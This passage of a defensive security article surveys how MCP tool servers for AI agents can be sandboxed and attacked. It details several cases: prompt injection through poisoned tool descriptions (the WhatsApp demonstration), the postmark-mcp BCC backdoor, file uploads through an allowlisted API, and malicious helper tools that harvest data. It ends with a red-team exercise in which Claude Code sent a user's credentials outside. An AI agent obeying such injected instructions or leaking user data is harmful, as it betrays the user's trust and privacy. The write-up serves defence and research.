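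No developer named a missing capability, which the paper reports as 100% recall, but the researchers' own check casts doubt on that figure. Two of them wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the same 96 servers and compared each capability with the generated versions. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%), but 23 of the 29 disagreements were capabilities that the generator had left out. The 96.4% also overstates how well the generator did, because most servers need only a few capabilities and it is easy to agree that, for example, a database tool doesn't use Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched exactly.

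The developers reviewed only the general capabilities, such as "outgoing network access". The specific host name stopped the altered Google Maps server, but none of these accuracy figures cover host names or folders.

The sandbox added little delay. Reading a file, writing a file, reading a variable and fetching a web page took 0.6 ms longer on average on a Mac and 0.29 ms longer on a Linux machine. Start-up, not counting installation, took about 90 to 430 ms longer, depending on the server and machine.

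### When the author is the attacker

Bühler and colleagues expect developers to distribute a manifest with each server. This works best when an attacker compromises a tool after an honest author has written its manifest. A malicious author can declare more permissions than the tool needs and give a plausible reason. For example, the manifest for a maps server could request read access to files "for offline maps". The user may still find the request odd and refuse it, which is more protection than an unconfined server offers, but protection again depends on the user's decision.

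An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can change the manifest along with the code. The host should therefore ask for approval again if a new manifest lists broader permissions than the approved one, much as ETDI does for tool definitions. Honest updates will also trigger these requests. Shen and colleagues describe how servers accumulate permissions as new features need more, while nobody removes the ones that only abandoned features needed.

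When a language model generates the manifest from the source code, the tool's author no longer writes the manifest but still controls the code the model reads. If someone had run the generator on the altered Google Maps server, a model that decoded the lists of numbers might have added the attacker's address as one the server needs. A model that failed to decode them would have left the address out, and the sandbox would have blocked the attack by luck. A malicious author could also try prompt injection on the generator by putting instructions in the code.

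A generated list of capabilities may be more useful as a check on the claims of the server's author. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* describes a program that searches a server's code for signs of capabilities such as running commands or writing files, and recommends matching container settings. If the program finds that a maps server can run commands and the manifest doesn't mention it, a reviewer has a good reason to look more closely.

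Other designs let the user write the policy. In Visual Studio Code, the user can switch on a sandbox for a local server and list the folders it may write to and the domains it may contact. According to Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*, rules denying access can cover all sandboxed servers, but rules allowing access apply to only one server each. This is sensible because it prevents one broad permission from applying to every tool. But the user has to know what each server needs, and the sandbox is available only on macOS and Linux.

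In many cases, Windows doesn't leave the choice of using a sandbox to the user. According to Microsoft, servers that an agent reaches through the Windows registry of MCP servers run by default in a contained session, which uses a separate account and can access only approved resources. Microsoft requires each contained server to have a manifest. Servers in a common package format, the MCP bundle, can't run this way. If a user installs one directly, it stays out of the registry unless the user turns on a setting named "Reduce protections for agent connectors".

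A reviewer at a registry or an employer is probably the best person to write the policy for a popular server. Bühler and colleagues' two annotators each spent eight hours writing manifests for 24 servers, or about 20 minutes per server. Adding exact folders and host names would take longer, but one reviewer's work could serve thousands of users.

### File access beyond a tool's purpose

Non-malicious tools often have much more file access than their descriptions suggest. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's own server for Git. One of its tools, git_add, marks files for inclusion in the next saved version of a project. Suppose text on a web page gets Alice's agent to call git_add with the path to her private login key, which is outside the project folder. Older versions of the server didn't check the path, so git_add would copy the key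 into the project's database. A second tool, which displays pending changes, would then return the key's contents to the model.

Both calls look like ordinary work on a project, and approving them doesn't let the user control which files the server's process can open. In a related flaw, another tool could turn any folder, including the one that holds the login keys, into a Git repository. The maintainers have since fixed the first flaw and removed the tool that caused the second.

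Huang, Tang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries to find out how common such problems are. They sorted 4,806 of them by purpose and found that 787 (16.4%) appeared to have access to files even though they weren't classified as file tools. Many of these have a good reason for that access, such as storing an agent's long-term memories, so the researchers use this mismatch only to decide which servers to examine further.

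More worryingly, their scan of the source code flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers (65.7%) for possible mistakes in handling file paths. Flawed checks made up 61.6% of the findings and missing checks 36.4%, which means many developers had tried to restrict paths but got it wrong. However, these warnings came from a language model, and most were not confirmed by a test.

For selected tools, the researchers worked out a narrow sandbox policy, planted a fake credential outside it, and ran three tests:

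1. They ran the attack without a sandbox and checked that the tool disclosed the credential.
2. They ran a normal request in the sandbox and checked that it still worked.
3. They repeated the attack in the sandbox and checked that the credential stayed secret.

The researchers confirmed 150 cases, and in 144 of them a plain file path was enough for the attack. A case counted as confirmed only if it passed all three tests, so these results don't mean that the sandbox has a 100% success rate. They do show that a policy can often be narrow enough to stop an attack and still let a tool do a normal task. The researchers did not measure how accurate their policies were, and one successful request doesn't prove that everything else the tool does would work.

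The study covered honest servers receiving hostile inputs and excluded malicious code. Excess access is just as useful to a malicious server author, who doesn't need to trick the model into supplying a path.

Huang, Tang and colleagues propose that MCP add a field to each tool's definition stating which files the tool may read and write, so that the host can show these permissions to the user and enforce them. A malicious tool author could also ask for too much access here. Limits are also harder to enforce on single tools than on whole servers, because a server's tools usually run in one process and the operating system applies the same limits to all of them. AgentBound's manifests likewise cover a whole server.

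### Fixed policies and changing tasks

Even a carefully written policy may suit one task and not the next. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a new project and then publish the project on GitHub. This is fine if the file contains only harmless settings, but if it contains a secret key, the agent leaks the key. A policy that allows connections to GitHub permits both outcomes, while one that forbids them stops the agent from publishing the code. Adam and colleagues expect users to disable such a restriction quickly. They give no data on how often this happens, but it is plausible when the restriction blocks something a developer does every day.

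One proposal is to set a new policy for each tool call. The tool's developer wraps every operation that affects files or the network in a small sandbox, which takes its rules from the call. An analyser reads the code in advance, lists the tool's possible effects and checks that none of them bypasses the sandbox. When the model requests a call, the host decides whether to allow those effects and sends suitable rules with the request. For the publishing task, the host could hide the settings file from the tool and allow access to the rest of the project.

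Adam and colleagues compared four set-ups in three scenarios, each with a harmless version to allow and a harmful version to block. The scenarios were the GitHub case, a file written to the wrong folder, and a tool that secretly reported usage data while the developer worked on confidential code.

| Set-up | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
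| One sandbox with a fixed policy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a policy for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox made three correct decisions out of six, no better than having no protection. But the researchers chose the three scenarios to illustrate the problem, and a different fixed policy would have given different results. Their own set-up also received the right policy each time, because the experiment assumed a reliable source of policies. In practice, a person or model would have to infer the user's intentions for every call, and would sometimes be wrong.

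The approach also requires tool developers to change their code, and the prototype analyses only Rust, whose strict rules make such analysis easier. According to a figure cited by Bühler and colleagues, 93.3% of MCP servers are written in JavaScript or Python. The wrappers are also part of the tool's own program, so if the analyser misses a way around them, the operating system won't stop the tool. It would be safer to use both methods, with a fixed outer limit around each server and narrower rules for individual calls.

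### Three places for the sandbox

Suppose Alice's agent uses a maps server, a file server for her current project and an email server. If each has its own sandbox, a hostile maps server can reach Google Maps and the key for it, but not her project or her email.

If the whole agent runs in one container, the container has to hold everything that any part of the agent needs, including the project files, the email password and connections to both online services. The maps server's process can then read Alice's source code and email it to a stranger, though no single tool needed both abilities. It may also be able to alter the other servers' program files. Shen and colleagues note that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined permissions of all its tools. In a shared sandbox, any tool's code can have those permissions without manipulating the model.

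Alternatively, the sandbox can cover only the code and commands that the model writes. This limits the damage from a bad command but does not restrict the maps server, which runs outside the sandbox.

| Placement | What a hostile maps server can reach | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sandbox per server | Google Maps and its key | Every server needs its own policy |
| One around the whole agent | Everything that the agent or any tool may use | Tools can attack one another |
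| Around code execution only | Everything in Alice's account | Local servers run unconfined |

One sandbox around the agent is still much better than none, because it protects the rest of the machine with a single policy. It also covers helper programs that Alice may not know about. She could put separate sandboxes inside it for the servers she trusts least.

### IsolateGPT and the shared context

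Sandboxing each server's process separately doesn't separate the text that the model reads. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design that does, built before MCP existed. It illustrates the problem with two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. A user asks for the cheapest ride, but Quick Ride's description contains an instruction to add $10 to every Metro Hail fare. In an ordinary agent, one model reads both descriptions, follows the instruction and recommends the wrong ride, even though neither app touches the other's files or process.

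IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, language model instance and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses the apps and passes messages between them. In the ride example, Quick Ride's instruction reaches only the model instance that works with Quick Ride. Another instance, with no app attached, receives the two fares and compares them.

Some tasks, such as attaching a file from cloud storage to an email, require apps to work together. The email app's model requests the function it needs from the hub, but isn't told which app provides it. The hub supplies a fixed format for the request and the reply, discards messages that don't fit, and asks the user for permission before passing on the rest. If the request doesn't match the hub's own plan for the task, the permission dialog includes a warning.

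Wu and colleagues tested 1,598 attacks with GPT-4. In an otherwise similar system without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, always with a warning, and could succeed only if the user agreed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the study did not test how users would respond. On benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the two systems performed equally well, and isolation added less than 30% to running time for about three quarters of requests.

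The hub still has to read text from the apps. It chooses apps by their descriptions, which Wu and colleagues assume somebody has vetted. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious description could manipulate this choice, and that a malicious app's output could disrupt or take over later steps.

Their alternative, ACE, first writes a plan using only the user's request, in general terms such as "read a file" and "send an email". It then matches each step to an installed app and carries out the plan without letting the apps' outputs change it. ACE blocked every attack in two standard collections and completed more than 80% of the tasks in a tool-use benchmark. A fixed plan is less suitable for work such as debugging, where each step depends on the result of the last.

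### Anthropic's choices for three products

Anthropic places the sandbox differently in each of its three main agent products. In claude.ai, its chat service, the model's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's own servers, with a temporary file system for each session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers. The drawback is that the agent can't work directly on the user's files.

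Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine. It originally let the agent read files freely but asked for approval before the agent wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox that lets commands read files, write only within the project folder, and use the network only with permission. The sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%, which should reduce alert fatigue.

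That sandbox covers the commands the agent runs. Local MCP servers, however, run with the user's full access, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code. To put everything inside a single boundary, a developer has to run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. Anthropic says its sandbox program can also confine a single MCP server. The program also blocks changes to risky settings files, including the one that lists a project's MCP servers.

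Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The first version put the whole agent in a virtual machine that could reach only Claude's settings folder and a folder the user had chosen. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides which commands to confine, and a malicious prompt or a careless click can lead it to make an exception. The first version of Cowork had no such program.

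Anthropic later moved two parts out of the virtual machine. One was the agent loop, the program that sends requests to the model and acts on its replies. Anthropic moved it because the whole product had stopped working when the virtual machine failed to start. An agent running outside can still talk to the user and help fix the problem. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the code the agent runs is still confined.

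Anthropic also moved the local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, and gives three reasons. They were harder to audit inside it, they tended to break when it was updated, and some had to communicate with programs on the user's computer, such as databases. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

This change gives up more protection than moving the agent loop did. In the first version, a malicious local server could damage the chosen folder, but the virtual machine kept it away from the user's other documents and login keys. Outside the virtual machine, the server has the same access as an ordinary program unless somebody confines it separately. The main protection is now the decision to install the server, and a second boundary is supposed to limit the damage when that decision is wrong.

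Anthropic gives good reasons not to put every server in that virtual machine, but they are weaker reasons not to confine the servers at all. A server that needs a local database could run on the host in its own sandbox, with access to that database and little else. Administrators could then allow the server without giving it access to every file in the user's account, though someone would have to write and maintain the sandbox's policy.

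## What a confined tool can still do

A tool confined to its own sandbox under a carefully written policy can still misuse the access the policy grants. It also returns text to a model that may have much wider permissions, and it may write files that other programs use later.

### The extra recipient in postmark-mcp

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. Its official MCP server, available on GitHub, lets an agent send messages, use templates and track campaigns. In September 2025, somebody copied the code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark later said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm.

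According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing message to the author's address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, marks the package as malicious from that version on.

Suppose Alice had run version 1.0.16 in a sandbox with no flaws. The tool can read only its own program files and contact only Postmark, and a supervisor outside the sandbox holds her Postmark key. She asks her agent to email a contract to Bob:

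1. The model calls the tool with Bob's address, a subject and the text of the message.
2. The tool prepares a request to Postmark and adds its author's address as a BCC recipient.
3. The proxy finds Postmark on the egress allowlist, the supervisor adds the key, and the request goes out.
4. Postmark delivers one copy to Bob and another to the author.
5. The tool reports that it has sent the message, which is true.

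This is misuse of granted permissions, which means harm a tool does using only the access it was properly given. The tool itself never contacts the author's server. Postmark makes that delivery from its own machines, where Alice's sandbox has no effect.

The sandbox does still limit her losses, because the tool can expose only what passes through it or what her Postmark key allows.

### Recipients, credentials and outgoing requests

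Neither Postmark nor Koi describes testing further controls against this attack, but the change was simple enough that we can infer how effective some would have been.

A limit on recipients has to be checked after the tool adds the second address, either in the proxy or at the email service. If the host application checks the arguments of the model's call instead, it finds only Bob's address. An assistant that writes only to colleagues could be limited to the company's own addresses, which would have blocked the copy. A sales assistant that writes to new customers every day could not use such a rule and would need a list of recipients for each task.

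A narrower key would not have stopped the copying, because even a key that only permits sending lets the tool add another recipient. It would protect whatever else a broader key could reach, such as any stored messages or account settings.

The most precise control is for the proxy to compare the outgoing request with the model's call. If the model's call names only Bob as a recipient and the request adds a stranger, the proxy refuses it. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, parse Postmark's request format and receive a copy of the original call from the host. Someone would have to build a separate check for each service.

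A malicious tool's author who expected the check could get around it if he were also one of Alice's correspondents. The tool could save her messages and add them to the next email she sent him. To detect this, the proxy would have to compare the text as well as the recipients, but an exact comparison is difficult because legitimate tools often change the text by filling in a template or adding a signature. The host could instead let the tool prepare a draft and have a trusted program send it, but the trusted program would then do most of what an email tool does.

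### Recorded downloads and estimated theft

The number of stolen emails is unknown. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads. This count includes the harmless versions and probably also automated builds and repeat installations, so it is a poor measure of how many people ran the malicious version.

Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and assumed that 20% of those copies were in active use, which would make 300 organisations. It also assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, and so estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily. Koi calls this a guess, and the result depends heavily on the 20%. If only 2% of the copies were active, the estimate would fall to 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

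The recorded dates cover a much shorter period than the months of email copying that Koi also warns about. The author uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, and the malware database listed it on 26 September. The author then deleted the package from npm, but machines that already had it could go on forwarding email until their owners noticed.

### An allowed domain grants every function behind it

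Someone outside Anthropic reported a similar problem in Claude Cowork. Its virtual machine's egress allowlist included api.anthropic.com because the product needs that address to reach the model. The address also offers other functions, including uploading files to an Anthropic account.

In the attack that Anthropic describes, a malicious file in the user's chosen folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist.

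No tool was malicious in this case, but a malicious tool in the same virtual machine could have made the same request without persuading the model.

Allowing a domain grants the use of every function the domain offers, and any of them might help an attacker. Anthropic therefore concluded that it had been wrong to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Anyone adding a domain needs to consider what a stranger with an account there could do. For example, many file-sharing sites, code repositories and messaging services let any customer upload data.

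Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. Each Cowork session has its own token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it, so a request with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material themselves. Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, a program that took over the virtual machine's kernel could probably interfere with the proxy.

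The fix ties the allowed domain to the user's own account, and the same idea could work for other services. For example, a proxy for a code-hosting site could reject every credential except the user's, so a tool couldn't upload files to a stranger's repository. The tool could still publish them in one of the user's own public repositories if the credential allowed it. The fix also wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which used its victims' own Postmark accounts.

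In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested an allowlist against tools written to steal data. They had a language model generate malicious variants of a note-reading tool and kept the 91 that did their normal job and leaked a planted secret without any defence in place. The allowlist stopped all 71 variants that sent the secret to a server that wasn't on the list, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. The researchers chose how many of each kind to include, so the overall rate of 78% doesn't predict how often an allowlist would stop real attacks. An attacker who knows about the allowlist would choose a permitted destination whenever one was useful.

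### The WhatsApp demonstration

A tool with no network access can still cause a leak through the text it gives the model. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with the code editor Cursor, connected to a trusted MCP server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. Cursor was also connected to the attacker's MCP server, which offered a tool that returns a fact of the day.

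The fact tool had a harmless description when the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions to send WhatsApp messages to a new number and include the user's recent chats, supposedly as a technical requirement. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the model followed these instructions and sent the chat history out through WhatsApp itself.

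In the WhatsApp attack, the model never called the malicious server's fact tool, and the two servers never communicated. Invariant Labs therefore states, correctly, that sandboxing the malicious server is not a relevant defence. However, the attack depended on sending messages to a new number, so a restriction on the trusted WhatsApp tool could have worked, such as allowing messages only to the user's existing contacts.

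Cursor asked for confirmation before sending, but the dialog was easy to misread. It identified the recipient only by a phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong, and showed only the start of the message, "Hi". To see the stolen chats, the user would have had to scroll sideways in a box with no visible scroll bar. A better dialog would show the contact's name, warn about unknown numbers and display the whole message.

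A second experiment used no malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, which reached the model when the agent listed recent chats. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder, and they had to make the text look like part of the tool's normal output. They suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description.

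Neither experiment measured a success rate, and both used models from early 2025. The best recent models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests rarely followed known attacks of this kind. An attack whose text looks like a normal part of the task may be harder for a model to recognise.

### Harvesting across tools

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), presented at the security conference NDSS, examines such an attack. Each malicious tool is offered as a helper for another, popular tool, for instance to prepare its input or check its results. The malicious tool contains no suspicious instructions, and the model calls it on its own just before or after the popular one.

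One example attack targets a tool that finds the nearest airport. A second, malicious tool is presented as a way to check the location first. It takes two inputs, the location the user gave and the user's current physical address. If the address is anywhere in the model's context, the model tends to supply it. The malicious tool can then send the address to its author's server. A sandbox policy may well allow the connection, because many legitimate tools also contact their author's server to do their work.

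The researchers call stealing data from other tools "harvesting". They also tested "polluting", in which the malicious tool corrupts another tool's input or result. In one example, a tool presented as a financial data checker raised a stock price in the data by 10%.

The study used its own program, Chord, to measure how many tools were open to these attacks. The 66 targets came from the public collections of two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. For each target, Chord had the language model GPT-4o write a matching malicious tool, then ran a test agent on five different requests that called for the target. If fewer than three runs succeeded, Chord could rewrite the malicious tool and try again. It then tested harvesting and polluting in the same way.

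| Attack | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | Total (66 tools) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent called the malicious tool alongside the target | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) |
| Harvesting | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) |
| Polluting | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

A target counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of the five runs, so these percentages are not success rates. For LangChain tools, the median success rate for harvesting was 100% when the malicious tool ran before its target but 30% when it ran afterwards. The sample leaves out tools that needed a paid account or a complicated set-up, and those tools may handle more valuable data.

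The researchers then added four existing defences, one at a time, and repeated the attacks on ten of the targets. One defence removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request, one marked where tool results began and ended, one scanned results for prompt injection, and one tried to cut unnecessary data from the inputs. When the malicious tool ran first, harvesting succeeded 49% of the time with no defence and 50% to 59% with a defence added. With only ten targets, the small increases may be due to chance, but the defences clearly didn't help much. They mostly look for text or data that doesn't belong to the task, but the malicious tool had made its request part of the task.

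Separating the tools didn't prevent the attack either. In IsolateGPT, which gives each app its own process and model, a malicious tool offered to add tax and tips to the fares from Metro Hail. The planner placed it directly after Metro Hail in all ten trials. IsolateGPT asks the user before passing data between apps, but the request would look reasonable to the user. ACE, which plans a task before reading any tool descriptions, chose a malicious copy of Metro Hail because the copy's description matched the plan more closely than the original's.

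It is unclear how well these results apply to current models. Of the three models tested, GPT-4o called the malicious tool most often. When the tool was designed to run first, GPT-4o called it 75% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 58% and Llama 4 Scout 26%. Li, Cui and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they better understand how the tools fit together. However, Chord had tuned the malicious tools on GPT-4o, and Llama 4 Scout often failed to write valid tool calls.

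Agents also give tools too much data when nobody is attacking them. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 scenarios each and found that agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. A malicious tool may therefore receive sensitive data without needing a description that tricks the agent into sending it.

### Separating private data from ways to send it

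These attacks need a model that has access to private data and some way to send it out. One defence is to make sure that no single agent has both while it is also reading text from strangers. Meta's Rule of Two, which Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, describes, is a rule of thumb for this. An agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it reads untrusted input
- it can reach private data
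- it can change something or send something out

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the WhatsApp server alone was enough to give the agent all three. Anyone with the user's number could send text to the model, the chats were private, and the server could send messages. The host could give the reading and sending functions to two different agents, with the sending agent receiving only what the user had typed or approved. For a task that needs both functions, such as answering Bob's latest message, the host could fix Bob as the only possible recipient.

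Applying the rule requires sorting the tools, and some tools that seem only to read can also send data. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. It counts 44 tools that only read the user's own data and 24 that write or act on the outside world. The remaining tool fetches web pages, and it belongs with the tools that can send data, because a web address can contain stolen data and the website's owner receives the whole address.

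That sorting relies on the tools' descriptions, which is reasonable for a benchmark with honest tools. If a tool might be malicious, its description can't be trusted to show where its inputs go. The location-checking tool in the harvesting study claimed only to check an address, but it was a way to send data out. It is safer to treat every third-party tool with network access, including every remote server, as a possible sender. A sandbox can stop a local tool from passing its inputs on directly by blocking its access to the network and to other programs. The tool can still put those inputs in its results for the model to carry elsewhere.

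Alhindi built a strict version of this separation on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment, and an agent can call only the functions it has permission to use. In an example accounts office, the agent that reads suppliers' emails can't make payments. A payment requires two other agents, one that can only approve payments and one that can only make them. The permissions can't change after the system starts, so an administrator can check what the agents can reach together before running it.

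On AgentDojo, this arrangement reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 48% to 7%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. The agents used GPT-4o mini, an older model that attackers could manipulate easily. The kernel also blocked 73% of attacks when Alhindi assumed the attacker controlled the agent's code. That figure is a better measure of the design because it doesn't depend on the model refusing anything.

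A permission determines which functions an agent may call, but the kernel can't check whether a particular call is right, so the approval agent may still approve a false invoice. The email agent may also repeat hidden instructions from a supplier's email to the agent that checks invoices, which may pass them to the agent in charge. Anthropic warns of a related mistake, in which a system trusts a summary more than the web page or email it summarizes because one of the system's own agents wrote it. The summary should be trusted no more than its source.

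### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that does this for agents. One label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and another can list the people who may read it.

When the model has read several items, its context gets the strictest combination of their labels. If any item is untrusted, so is the context. For confidentiality, FIDES takes the intersection of the lists of readers:

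$$R_{\text{context}} = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read a sales plan, but only Alice and Bob may read a salary list. Once the model has read both, only Alice and Bob may read what it writes. If the agent then tries to email Carol, the host blocks the email, even if it is only about sales.

FIDES assumes that everything in the context may have influenced everything the model writes afterwards, which avoids the difficult problem of working out which sentence came from which document. Older tracking systems follow exact values through a program's memory, but *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that language models paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so a stolen fact may share no words with its source.

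The drawback is that one untrusted email would restrict the agent for the rest of the task. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the main model. Suppose a user wants a summary of recent emails on a project sent to her manager, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward her mail to a stranger. With data hidden in this way, the task could go as follows:

1. The host stores the emails under a name, such as x, and shows the main model only the name.
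2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise x. The host stores the summary as y.
3. The main model calls the email tool with the manager's address and y.
4. The host checks the labels. The address came from the user's own request, and the manager may read the project emails, so it allows the call.

The hidden instruction may distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the model that chooses the recipient never reads it. For questions with a short answer, FIDES can also force the second model to reply in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for the reply to carry instructions.

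With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks switched off, its added mechanisms reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. FIDES's guarantees hold only if the labels and policies are correct, and someone has to supply them for every tool and data source.

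FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it offers no guarantee against the poisoned-description attack in the WhatsApp demonstration, although it does cover attacks through an incoming message. A host could label third-party descriptions as untrusted, but the model has to read them to choose a tool, so every later action would carry that label. Descriptions therefore still need to be approved before the model reads them.

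Labels in the host would not have stopped postmark-mcp either. The host would have approved the call because Bob was allowed to read the contract, and the tool would then have added the other recipient.

### Data that a tool keeps between calls

A local MCP server usually runs for a whole session, so it can keep data from one call and use it in a later one. Aun and colleagues built a malicious tool that does this while extracting text from scanned documents with an online text-recognition service. In one call, the tool receives a salary sheet that it isn't allowed to send to the service. In a later call, it receives an invoice that it is allowed to send, and it sends the salary sheet along with the invoice.

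MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's system for restricting the files, programs and network destinations of MCP tools, blocked direct transfers to an unlisted server in every trial when its kernel controls were on. But the text-recognition tool leaked data in all three trials under each of the system's seven configurations, because the data went to a permitted destination.

Labels can fail in the same way if they describe only the current call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system that separates an agent's plan from the data it reads and restricts how outside data can affect the agent's behaviour. Aun and colleagues gave CaMeL's published code a tool that read a private email in one call and repeated the text in the next. CaMeL labelled the second result public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient. This happened only when whoever set up the system had wrongly declared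 that the tool had no side effects, which is an easy mistake to make when the tool's author hides what it does.

Restarting the tool before each call clears its memory, but a single call may contain both the invoice and the salary sheet. The researchers' system, germline execution, starts the tool once without any user data and makes temporary copies of that clean process for each call. Each copy receives only the data that its destinations are allowed to receive. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service gets only the invoice, so the hidden code can't send the salary sheet to that service.

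In 153 attack runs, the researchers detected no leaks with this system. Conventional confinement with labels leaked in 33.3% of the runs, and adding a fresh process for every call reduced that to 9.8%. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and looked for planted secrets, so they would have missed a leak in an encoding they didn't check for. They also give a proof that the design prevents such leaks, provided that the copies are properly confined and the original process holds no user data.

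Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 ms, and one that needed three took 97 ms, which is a small delay for an agent that waits seconds for its model. Four official MCP servers worked without modification and returned the same results as before, apart from the time on a clock. The larger burden is labelling the data and deciding which destinations may receive each label. The method also can't copy a remote server, so it must treat a remote tool's reply as if it may contain anything the tool could have received earlier.

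Germline execution would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp. Postmark had to receive the message to deliver it, and the harm came from an instruction to deliver it to one more person. Aun and colleagues say their system does not prevent harmful commands sent to a permitted destination. Stopping such commands still requires checking the recipients or the request itself.

### Files that leave the sandbox

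A confined tool can still write files that a trusted program outside the sandbox may later run. Any file the tool could have changed should therefore count as untrusted, even in the user's own project folder. Anthropic recommends treating a project's settings with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. The same caution applies to notes that an agent saves for later sessions, because the agent reloads any malicious instructions in them each time it starts.

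*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that has a stricter rule: no party may both write a file and run it. A file needs approval before it runs, and the approval covers only the file's exact contents, so a changed file needs a new one. In one example, an agent builds a program but can't run it. A second agent runs the approved program but can't alter it, has no network access and can write only to a new, empty folder.

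## Monitoring tools and responding to unexpected actions

Monitoring detects unexpected actions by comparing what a tool does with what it declared it would need, what it has done before, and what the user asked for. Each comparison catches different attacks.

### What counts as unexpected

Comparing a tool's actions with its declared permissions works from the first day of use. If the weather tool's manifest lists one web address and no personal files, an attempt to open Alice's login key is unexpected. The comparison doesn't detect misuse of granted permissions, such as the extra recipient that postmark-mcp added to emails. A malicious author can also avoid alarms by declaring more permissions than the tool needs. Honest authors can cause false alarms by leaving permissions out of their declarations. Such omissions may explain the unannounced network activity that Tan and colleagues found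 in four repositories.

Comparing a tool's current behaviour with its past behaviour can reveal that an attacker has taken over a legitimate tool. If a notes tool has contacted one server for six months and contacts a second one today, somebody should find out why. Shen and colleagues point out that some servers load part of their code from the internet as they run, so their behaviour can change while the installed package and its hash stay the same. However, a tool that was malicious from its first call has no record of legitimate behaviour for comparison. Updates and new tasks also change what legitimate tools do, so the comparison tends to produce many false alarms.

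Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request can catch attacks that reach the agent through text. Suppose Alice asks for a forecast, and a poisoned tool description leads the agent to email her files to a stranger. The email tool has permission to send files and may do so every day, so the call is unexpected only because Alice asked for something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents can stay within their permissions while exceeding the scope of the task. To detect this, a monitor has to interpret the request, which is often vague.

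This comparison fails when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The upload matched the user's request, but a rule that blocked access to the credentials would have stopped it.

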